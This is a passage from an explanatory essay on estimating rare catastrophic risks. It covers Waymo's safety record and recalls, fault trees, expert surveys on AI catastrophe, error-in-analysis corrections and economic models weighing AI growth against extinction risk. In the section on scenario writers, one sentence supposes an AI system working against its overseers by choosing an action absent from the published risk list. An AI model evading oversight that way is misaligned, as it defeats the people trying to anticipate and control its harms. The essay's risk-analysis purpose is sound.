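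The time needed to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers depends on how much safer they are. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a death rate 20% below the human one would require about 11 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than fifty years at its mid-2026 pace. The mileage figure assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to detect, but Kalra and Paddock's formula is unreliable for them because it uses a bell-shaped curve to approximate the number of deaths. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), this approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few.

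The objection is sound. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. If Waymo's cars are that much safer, its record should probably show it by around the end of 2027.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show this. A single machine running continuously would need about 342,000 years. A thousand identical machines would need about 342 years, and nobody could change the design during that time.

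Waymo's record is very large by the standards of product testing, but at an average of 25 miles per hour it amounts to about 11 million hours, less than 1/270 of what the test requires.

Two papers made the general case in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could establish such low failure rates. They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that one can compensate when another fails. If two versions each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each version to that level would take about eleven years on one machine, or one year on eleven machines. But the teams may make the same mistakes, and ruling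 that out means measuring how often both versions fail together, which again takes billions of hours of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. A record with no failures supports confident predictions only for periods much shorter than the record.

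*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes later work that reconsidered Kalra and Paddock's problem. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so they already have some confidence in its safety, and the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to it. This makes the required mileage smaller, provided the earlier confidence was justified. The post still defends the simple calculation as a check, because some claims of great safety rest on too little evidence even if we assume that every mile is relevant and that nothing changes.

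### When the software changes

A car company can replace the driving software in all its self-driving cars overnight. The miles the old software drove are then evidence about a system that is no longer in use.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good example. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, describes the fault. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove past.

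The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on September 22. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but the miles driven before the release could not have revealed the fault. The same fault was in 3,067 cars. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions, so the crash figures above do not include these incidents.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after learning of one incident. It thought earlier ones were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and 17 and issued a formal recall in December. By then, the schools in Austin had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling, according to an email to the company from Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations.

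The update did not end the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The wrong answer came from a person, so correcting the software's reasoning about blocked buses would not have prevented this incident.

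On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether a software repair was adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. Its main reason was that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

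Most incidents came after the repair, but that is little evidence of whether it worked unless we also compare the miles driven before and after. The fault was on the road for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and the fleet drove about 18 million miles in that time, at two million a week. In the following year it drove well over 100 million. The later incidents could therefore outnumber the earlier ones even if the repair prevented three-quarters of the incidents that would otherwise have occurred. Judging the repair requires the number of incidents per mile before and after it, or better still per encounter with a stopped bus. Bot Mutiny reports that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing.

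Still, the rule of three shows that Waymo could have tested the repair quickly. Twelve citations in 18 million miles is one per 1.5 million. If the repair had changed nothing, the fleet would have had only a 5% chance of driving 4.5 million miles without another citation, and it covered that distance in little more than two weeks. A record of use is a good way to check a repair when the fault is this common, but a poor way when the fault causes one death in a billion miles.

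Waymo combines the miles of all its software releases in its safety figures, pointing out that researchers commonly do this and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. But suppose a release stays on the road for ten weeks and drives 40 million miles without a death. Taken alone, that record shows only that the release's death rate is below 7.5 per 100 million miles, a limit about seven times the human rate. Any stronger claim assumes that the new release is at least as safe as the old ones. The release that introduced the school-bus fault was worse than earlier ones in one respect.

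### When the conditions change

A record of use shows how often machines fail in the conditions where they have worked, and the rate may differ elsewhere. Suppose a car has one crash per million miles on dry roads and 20 per million in snow. In a city without snow, its record will show one crash per million miles. If a tenth of the miles in the next city are snowy, the same car will have 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 crashes per million miles there. Waymo says that its present cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its own crash figures nor the human figures used for comparison include driving in snow.

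Waymo's comparison also doesn't cover freeways, where its cars have had problems. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software over how its cars behaved around freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA, the company had already restricted freeway driving, and it began to resume it on June 25 after an update. By November, Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and the company recalled 4,488 of them and took them off freeways again. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo had no final repair at the time.

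In another recall in 2026, NHTSA found that Waymo's software might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather until it had a permanent remedy. The tighter limits also keep the cars closer to the conditions in which they have a record, which is sensible when their behavior elsewhere is unknown.

Assessors can correct for this by keeping a separate count for each set of conditions and applying the rule of three to each count. If a fleet has driven 270 million miles on city streets and one million on freeways without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per 90 million miles on city streets, but the record shows only that it is probably below three per million miles on freeways.

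### When one fault can reach the whole fleet

The rule of three requires independent trials. Each car's miles come close to meeting this condition for failures such as worn brakes or a dirty sensor, but not for common-cause failures. If a bad update would make every car crash at midnight, 10,000 cars getting through the night would count as one trial, not 10,000.

For a fleet-wide failure, each year of the fleet's operation is one trial, however many miles the cars drove. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, which makes about six trials. With so few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than the shortcut. Setting (1 − *p*)^6 = 0.05 gives *p* = 39%. On this evidence alone, six years without a fleet-wide disaster are compatible with a 39% chance of one each year.

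Counting updates instead of years as trials adds no information, because it only divides the same six years into smaller pieces. Suppose the company sends out 50 updates a year. Six years then give 300 trials, and the upper bound falls to 1% per update. But a 1% chance at each of 50 updates gives a 39% chance over a year, the same bound as when counting years.

A larger fleet does not help either. Ten times as many cars drive ten times as many miles, which gives a much better estimate of ordinary crashes but still only one trial a year for the shared fault, and that fault could crash ten times as many cars. Showing from experience alone that the yearly chance of a fleet-wide disaster is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without one. Other companies' fleets add trials if their software doesn't share the same faults. Ten such fleets running for six years without a disaster would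 lower the upper bound to about 5%.

The reasons for thinking that Waymo's chance of disaster each year is much lower than 39% come from how the company tests its updates and how many cars receive an update at once, not from its mileage. For instance, Waymo sent out its school-bus repair in stages over 12 days.

Shared faults are much more common than fleet-wide disasters. Waymo made at least four software recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, one over school buses, one over standing water and two over freeways. None of the faults is known to have injured many people at once, partly because each mattered only when a car met a school bus, a flood or a closed lane, and the cars did not all do so at the same time. But even if the four recalls were independent trials, they would be too few to rule out a chance of about one in two that the next shared fault will do harm on a much larger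 scale.

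## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

A clean record is weak evidence about fleet-wide disasters, so a tighter estimate requires other evidence. Analysts can look at the separate steps that would lead to the disaster, many of which happen often enough to count. Where no one has counted the steps, analysts ask experts.

### Fault trees and event trees

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), traces the step-by-step method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the results.

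An analyst builds a fault tree by starting from the accident and working backwards to its causes. If several things must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small.

Take a company with 10,000 household robots, and an accident in which all of them start thrashing at once. (The numbers here are invented.) It could happen in two ways:

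- **A faulty update.** The company's programmers write a dangerous fault about once in five years. Its tests miss 1 in 50 such faults, and a trial release to a few homes misses 1 in 20. That makes 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0002 a year.
- **An intruder.** Someone breaks into the company's network about once in 20 years, and 1 in 500 of these intruders can send commands to the robots. That makes 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001 a year.

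Together they give 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000 a year. Nobody has ever seen this accident, but the company may well have records of how many faults its tests missed.

An event tree starts with the accident and traces its possible consequences, branching wherever something might limit the harm. Suppose a remote stop works nine times in ten, and when it fails, owners switch off most of the robots by hand eight times in ten.

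| After the robots start thrashing | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remote stop works | 0.00027 | 2 | 0.00054 |
| It fails, but owners stop most robots | 0.000024 | 20 | 0.00048 |
| It fails, and owners cannot stop them | 0.000006 | 300 | 0.00180 |

The last outcome in the tree follows only 2% of these accidents but accounts for 64% of the expected deaths. If the remote stop failed once in 100 times instead of once in 10, expected deaths would fall by about 70%.

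### When the steps share a cause

The calculation for the faulty update multiplied 1 in 50 by 1 in 20 to estimate that 1 fault in 1,000 gets past both checks. This estimate is correct only if the faults that escape the tests are no harder than others for the trial release to catch.

Suppose that 1 in 100 dangerous faults takes effect only on a certain date, after both checks have ended, so neither check reveals it. The tests still miss 1 in 50 faults overall and the trial release still misses 1 in 20, so the company's records for each check look the same as before. But about 1.04% of faults now get past both checks, made up of the 1% that depend on the date and about 0.04% that both checks miss by chance. That is about ten times the 0.1% found by multiplying the two miss rates, and it raises the yearly chance of the accident from 0.0003 to about 0.0022.

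Analysts can account for dependence between checks by estimating how often each check fails when the earlier ones have failed. The trial release misses 5% of all dangerous faults, but 52% of those that the tests missed. Analysts can record such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more likely. This is difficult because the number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten.

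Most current models of AI risk treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders, so an attack that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also found that published estimates tend to neglect these dependencies.

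A tree also leaves out any cause nobody thought of. That is a bigger problem for general-purpose AI than for a reactor, whose engineers can work from a list of pumps and valves.

### Asking experts

When there are no records for a branch of a tree, analysts can use expert elicitation. They define the event precisely, ask specialists for its probability and combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance. In the Delphi version, the experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons, and can change their minds without embarrassment.

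*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, run with researchers at MIT. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

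"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The study covered two futures, one in which governments and companies add no new protections against AI risks and one in which they adopt practical, cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks.

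| Risk | No new protections | 95% interval for the average | Practical protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new protections. Adding these chances together would be a mistake, because one disaster could belong to several categories. The 21.5% figure is also not the chance of a million deaths, because a financial loss with no deaths could count as a catastrophe.

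The intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, so they make the experts look more united than they were. With at most 163 people answering, the average for dangerous capabilities could be this uncertain only if their answers varied widely. A rough calculation puts the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, between 14 and 31 percentage points. Saeri and colleagues say the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no past cases, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

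The second exercise comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions every few months. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and in which panelists considered two sizes of disaster.

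The smaller event was one driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

The larger was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million people. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI improves:

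| | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" meant that AI in 2030 would be only a capable assistant, and "rapid" meant that it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Some forecasters doubted that any disaster would grow so large, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

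These medians don't show how far apart the answers were. An earlier analysis of the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Estimates of the chance of extreme outcomes can differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI threatens humanity. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

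### Why these figures are not measured frequencies

When a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 20 of them. But 2025 to 2030 will happen only once. If those years pass without a catastrophe, that will be only weak evidence against an estimate of 21.5%, because that estimate already implies a 78.5% chance of no catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe.

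The answers also depend on who is asked. Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and in this study they rated only their own specialties. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% among experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. No one has a track record on questions like this, though superforecasters have a better one on ordinary questions.

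The two 2026 exercises are hard to reconcile. The median LEAP expert gave the smaller disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The MIT panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from a single category of risk by September 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The MIT figure may be higher partly because the study also counted damage to democracy and privacy.

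Another part may be arithmetic, because the MIT study reports means and LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. Both are valid summaries, but a reader who doesn't know which one a study used could misjudge the typical expert's view by a factor of ten.

When the same people estimate several probabilities, their comparisons are more trustworthy than the individual estimates. An expert who exaggerates every risk may still be right that faster progress makes a catastrophe several times more likely, or that protections would help. But the intervals for the top few risks in the MIT ranking overlap, so we can't tell which is the worst.

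### Scenario writers and underwriters

Experts can only estimate the chance of events that someone has described to them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to describe more of these events without letting vivid details make them seem more likely than they are. One team writes scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, judges them.

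In each round, the writers produce a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who does what, in what order, and where someone could have prevented it. The underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost. The organizers combine these estimates with data on past disasters, publish a revised total and commission another scenario.

The approach follows an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive cesium and a specified wind direction. The insurers then estimated their losses, even though no such attack has ever taken place.

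Suppose a disaster that has never happened has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year. Analysts who rely on past disasters might have only a 20% chance of thinking of this one, in which case they would, on average, count $10 million of that annual loss and miss $40 million.

This assumes that the underwriters get the probability right, or at least that their errors cancel out. Carpenter and colleagues make the second assumption in their main model, and much of their argument depends on it. If underwriters tend to overestimate strange new dangers, every extra scenario adds to the overestimate. Separating the two groups should help, since the underwriters have no stake in the story, but not if both groups share the same fears. The Atlanta exercise is also a weak test of the underwriters' accuracy, because insurers had to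 estimate only the size of the loss and not its probability, which is harder to estimate.

The proposal has other acknowledged limits. Writers may favour disasters that are dramatic or resemble past events, and nobody will think of some dangers. An AI system working against its overseers might even choose an action because it was missing from the published list.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a 2026 workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling, who named several obstacles that affect all of these methods:

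- Models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so their totals may be best read as minimum estimates.
- Tests of AI systems measure what a system can do, and it takes further guesswork to get from there to the harm it would cause in the world.
- Few people know both a field such as biology and how AI is changing it.
- There are no past catastrophes against which to check a prediction.

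Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help, because each new branch of a tree needs a probability, which may be a guess. The participants preferred to build several models on different assumptions and compare them. If the estimated size of a risk varies between models but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, that may be enough to choose the safeguard. The participants also suggested testing parts of a model by experiment, such as by measuring how much an AI system helps novices complete a hacking task.

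### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose that a company's engineers have done all this carefully and report a one-in-a-billion yearly chance that their whole fleet will fail at once. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of disaster *if the engineers' analysis is right*. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | analysis right) × P(right) + P(disaster | analysis wrong) × P(wrong)

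The upright bar means "given that". Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then:

P(disaster) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is one in a million, a thousand times the engineers' figure, and almost all of it comes from the second part. Even if the engineers improved the design until their figure was one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million. Beyond a certain point, only a more reliable analysis can justify a lower estimate.

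The correction matters most for tiny probabilities. With the same chance of a mistake, an estimate of 10% would hardly change.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which implied that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The risk of a mistake is especially high in long arguments. One safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 3 in 1,000 chance of error.

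Experts can also get the physics wrong when they know lives depend on it. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

### Is the second probability just a guess?

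The obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability of disaster if the analysis is wrong. By choosing that number, a critic can get almost any answer:

| Chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

The objection is right that the formula cannot produce a precise estimate. But the engineers, as much as their critics, need an estimate of the chance of disaster if their analysis is wrong. To keep the overall figure close to one in a billion, they have to believe that this chance is well below one in a million, and their analysis cannot support such a strong claim.

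Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if the argument was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

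Finding a mistake in a safety argument doesn't show that the danger is real. It leaves people with whatever they had reason to believe before they heard the argument. For example, the Brookhaven analysis put the collider's risk below 2 in a billion a year. When the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion.

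The missing probability should therefore be estimated from the evidence that remains once the analysis is set aside. That evidence is less reassuring for a fleet of robots than for a collider. Companies do send out faulty updates, and Waymo recalled its driving software at least four times in a year. A disaster would require only a more serious fault of the same kind. No such evidence suggests that dropping a pencil could end the world, so the formula gives no reason to stop dropping pencils. Ord and colleagues add that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world.

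Another objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high. This is true of estimates in general, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion and too low by far more, so allowing for mistakes raises it. For the same reason, allowing for mistakes lowers an estimate that disaster is almost certain.

A second analysis can greatly reduce the chance of being wrong, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two teams that rely on the same data may make the same mistakes, just as the company's two checks both missed the date-dependent faults.

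The household robot example shows how much this matters for less extreme estimates. After the correction for date-dependent faults, the tree gave a 0.0022 chance of the accident each year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tree leaves out something important, and that the yearly chance of the accident would then be 1%. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.0022 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3 in 1,000. It falls to about 2 in 1,000 if the 1% guess is ten times too high, and rises to about 12 in 1,000 if the guess is ten times too low. The company should report that whole range. It could then try to narrow the range by asking outsiders to build their own tree without seeing the first one.

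## Putting harms and benefits on one scale

Weighing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident against cheaper taxi rides or faster medical research requires measuring both in the same units. Economists usually choose money, which means putting a price on preventing deaths. Governments already do this when they decide how safe roads and factories should be.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total a society will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies generally use about $10 million when they set health, safety and environmental rules, according to Stanford GSB (2026). Economists infer such figures from people's choices,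 including how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job or how much they will spend on safety features in a car.

On this scale, the steady machine and the disaster machine each do $10 million of expected harm a year. The sum can also include other losses. If the disaster also destroyed $5 billion of buildings, the disaster machine's expected harm would be 0.001 × ($10 billion + $5 billion), or $15 million a year.

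The figure describes small risks and becomes less reliable as the risk grows. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death can't pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance, and might not accept a 50% chance for any sum. The figure is not the price at which anyone would agree to die, and it does not limit what a country should spend to rescue a particular trapped miner. It measures only what safety is worth to the people in danger, so their families' grief has to be counted separately.

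The value of a statistical life also rises with income. European estimates are about half the American ones, as the economist Judith Chevalier notes in *Existential AI risk* (2025). The difference reflects what people can afford to pay, not how much they want to live, so an assessor comparing deaths in several countries has good reason to use one figure for all.

### The break-even probability

Once everything is in money, an assessor can work out how likely a disaster would have to be to cancel a technology's benefits. Let *B* be the yearly benefits compared with the realistic alternative, *H* the routine costs and harms, and *D* the harm one disaster would do. The expected harms equal the benefits when *H* + *pD* = *B*, so the break-even probability is

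*p* = (*B* − *H*) / *D*

Suppose each of the invented company's 10,000 household robots is worth $1,000 a year to society after routine costs and injuries, for a total of $10 million a year. In the event tree, an accident in which all the robots started thrashing killed 9.4 people on average, a loss of $94 million at $10 million per death. The break-even probability is therefore 10/94, or about 11% a year. The company estimated the real probability at 0.2% to 1.2%. Even the top of that range is far below 11%, so the robots are worth having on expected harm, and the company doesn't need a more precise estimate to conclude this.

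Now suppose that nobody could stop the robots once they started, so that every accident killed 300 people. Each accident would do $3 billion of harm, and the break-even probability would be about 3.3 in 1,000, which is inside the company's range. Whether the benefits outweigh the expected harm would then depend on the true probability of an accident, which the company doesn't know. The company would probably do better to build a working remote stop than to commission another estimate.

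### The cost of waiting for better machines

A machine's benefits can include preventing deaths, in which case delaying its use leads to deaths too. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies for self-driving cars in the United States. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying factors such as how fast the cars spread and improved. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

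A smaller example with invented numbers shows where such a result comes from. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would do a tenth of its driving. Cars that are 10% safer than people would prevent 400 deaths a year, and cars that are 90% safer would prevent 3,600. If the better cars will arrive in ten years whether or not the first ones are used, waiting for them leads to 4,000 more deaths. If using the first cars on real roads would bring the better ones five years sooner, waiting leads to 5 × 400 + 5 × 3,600 = 20,000 more deaths. Most of the case for starting early therefore depends on the assumption that the cars improve faster when people use them.

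An early start could also delay the better cars. Suppose that after two years a self-driving car does something so shocking that the government bans them all until year 15. The two years of use save 800 lives, but the five extra years without better cars lead to 18,000 more deaths, for a net loss of 17,200 lives. The early start still saves more lives on average if the chance of such a ban is below about 54%, assuming experience speeds up improvement, or below about 19% if it doesn't.

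In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Waymo kept operating, so the damage to the technology as a whole was limited.

Waymo's record also makes the choice look less stark than it did in 2017. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes is better than the 75% standard, though nobody can yet show the same for deaths. No regulator could have enforced a rule that cars must cause 10% fewer deaths, because by Kalra and Paddock's method, detecting an improvement that small would take more than 40 billion miles of driving.

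The break-even formula can also include a shared fault that crashes a whole fleet. In the invented country, the early start saves an average of 2,000 lives a year over the decade if the cars learn from use. A fleet-wide crash that killed 10,000 people would cancel that benefit only if it had at least a 20% chance of happening each year.

### How much risk of extinction would faster growth justify?

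For self-driving cars, both the benefits and the worst disasters have limits. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones considered a case in which AI might make everyone far richer or kill everyone, and asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop.

*An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the simplest version. Society turns AI on for *T* years and then turns it off for good. While AI is on, consumption grows at a rate *g* and there is a yearly chance *δ* that everyone dies. Once it is off, consumption stays where it is. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets society face the whole risk at the start and, if it survives, enjoy the higher consumption at once. If consumption today is 1, society chooses *T* to make this as large as possible:

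e^(−*δT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*))

The first term is the chance of survival. The second is utility, the well-being that people get from a year at the new level of consumption. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which society should stop:

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about six in the United States, according to the surveys behind the model. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is ten, and society should leave AI on until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2%, the right side is five, which is already less than the value of a year of life, so society should never turn AI on.

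How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Solving the equation for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk gives very different answers:

| Risk aversion | Years with AI on | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
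| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With a risk aversion of 2, utility is *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Instant, unlimited wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, because a 6/7 chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Hardly anyone would accept a 99% chance of dying for any fortune, which is a reason to prefer a utility function with a ceiling.

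The answer changes again if AI makes people live longer, because extra years don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. Jones's fuller model includes an AI that halves the death rate. To simplify, suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each future year 1% less than the one before. A life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of present well-being. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67. People who cared only about their own lives would accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death in exchange, even if AI made them no richer.

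The acceptable risk falls below that 25% if safe alternatives can provide some of the benefit, and it falls further the more they provide. Suppose specialised medical AI could deliver half of the reduction in the death rate with no risk of extinction. A life without the dangerous system would then be worth about 57 years, and the acceptable risk would be about 14%.

The forum post makes a similar correction for growth. Jones's simple version assumes no growth without AI, but the post assumes 2% a year. In one case this cut the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15, and in another it meant that society should never turn AI on. The post also models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did more harm than good because it delayed the benefits of growth. It helped when risk aversion was low and either people gave more weight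 to the future or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9%. The gain could then be up to 3.27% of the future's discounted value, compared with losses of around 0.4% in other cases.

### How much should society spend on reducing the risk?

The choice between using AI and doing without it leaves out the option of making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that AI development would go ahead and asked how much safety is worth. A comparison with Covid-19 prompted the paper. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, the country's yearly output, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, valuing a life at $10 million implies that each American should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to remove that chance, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

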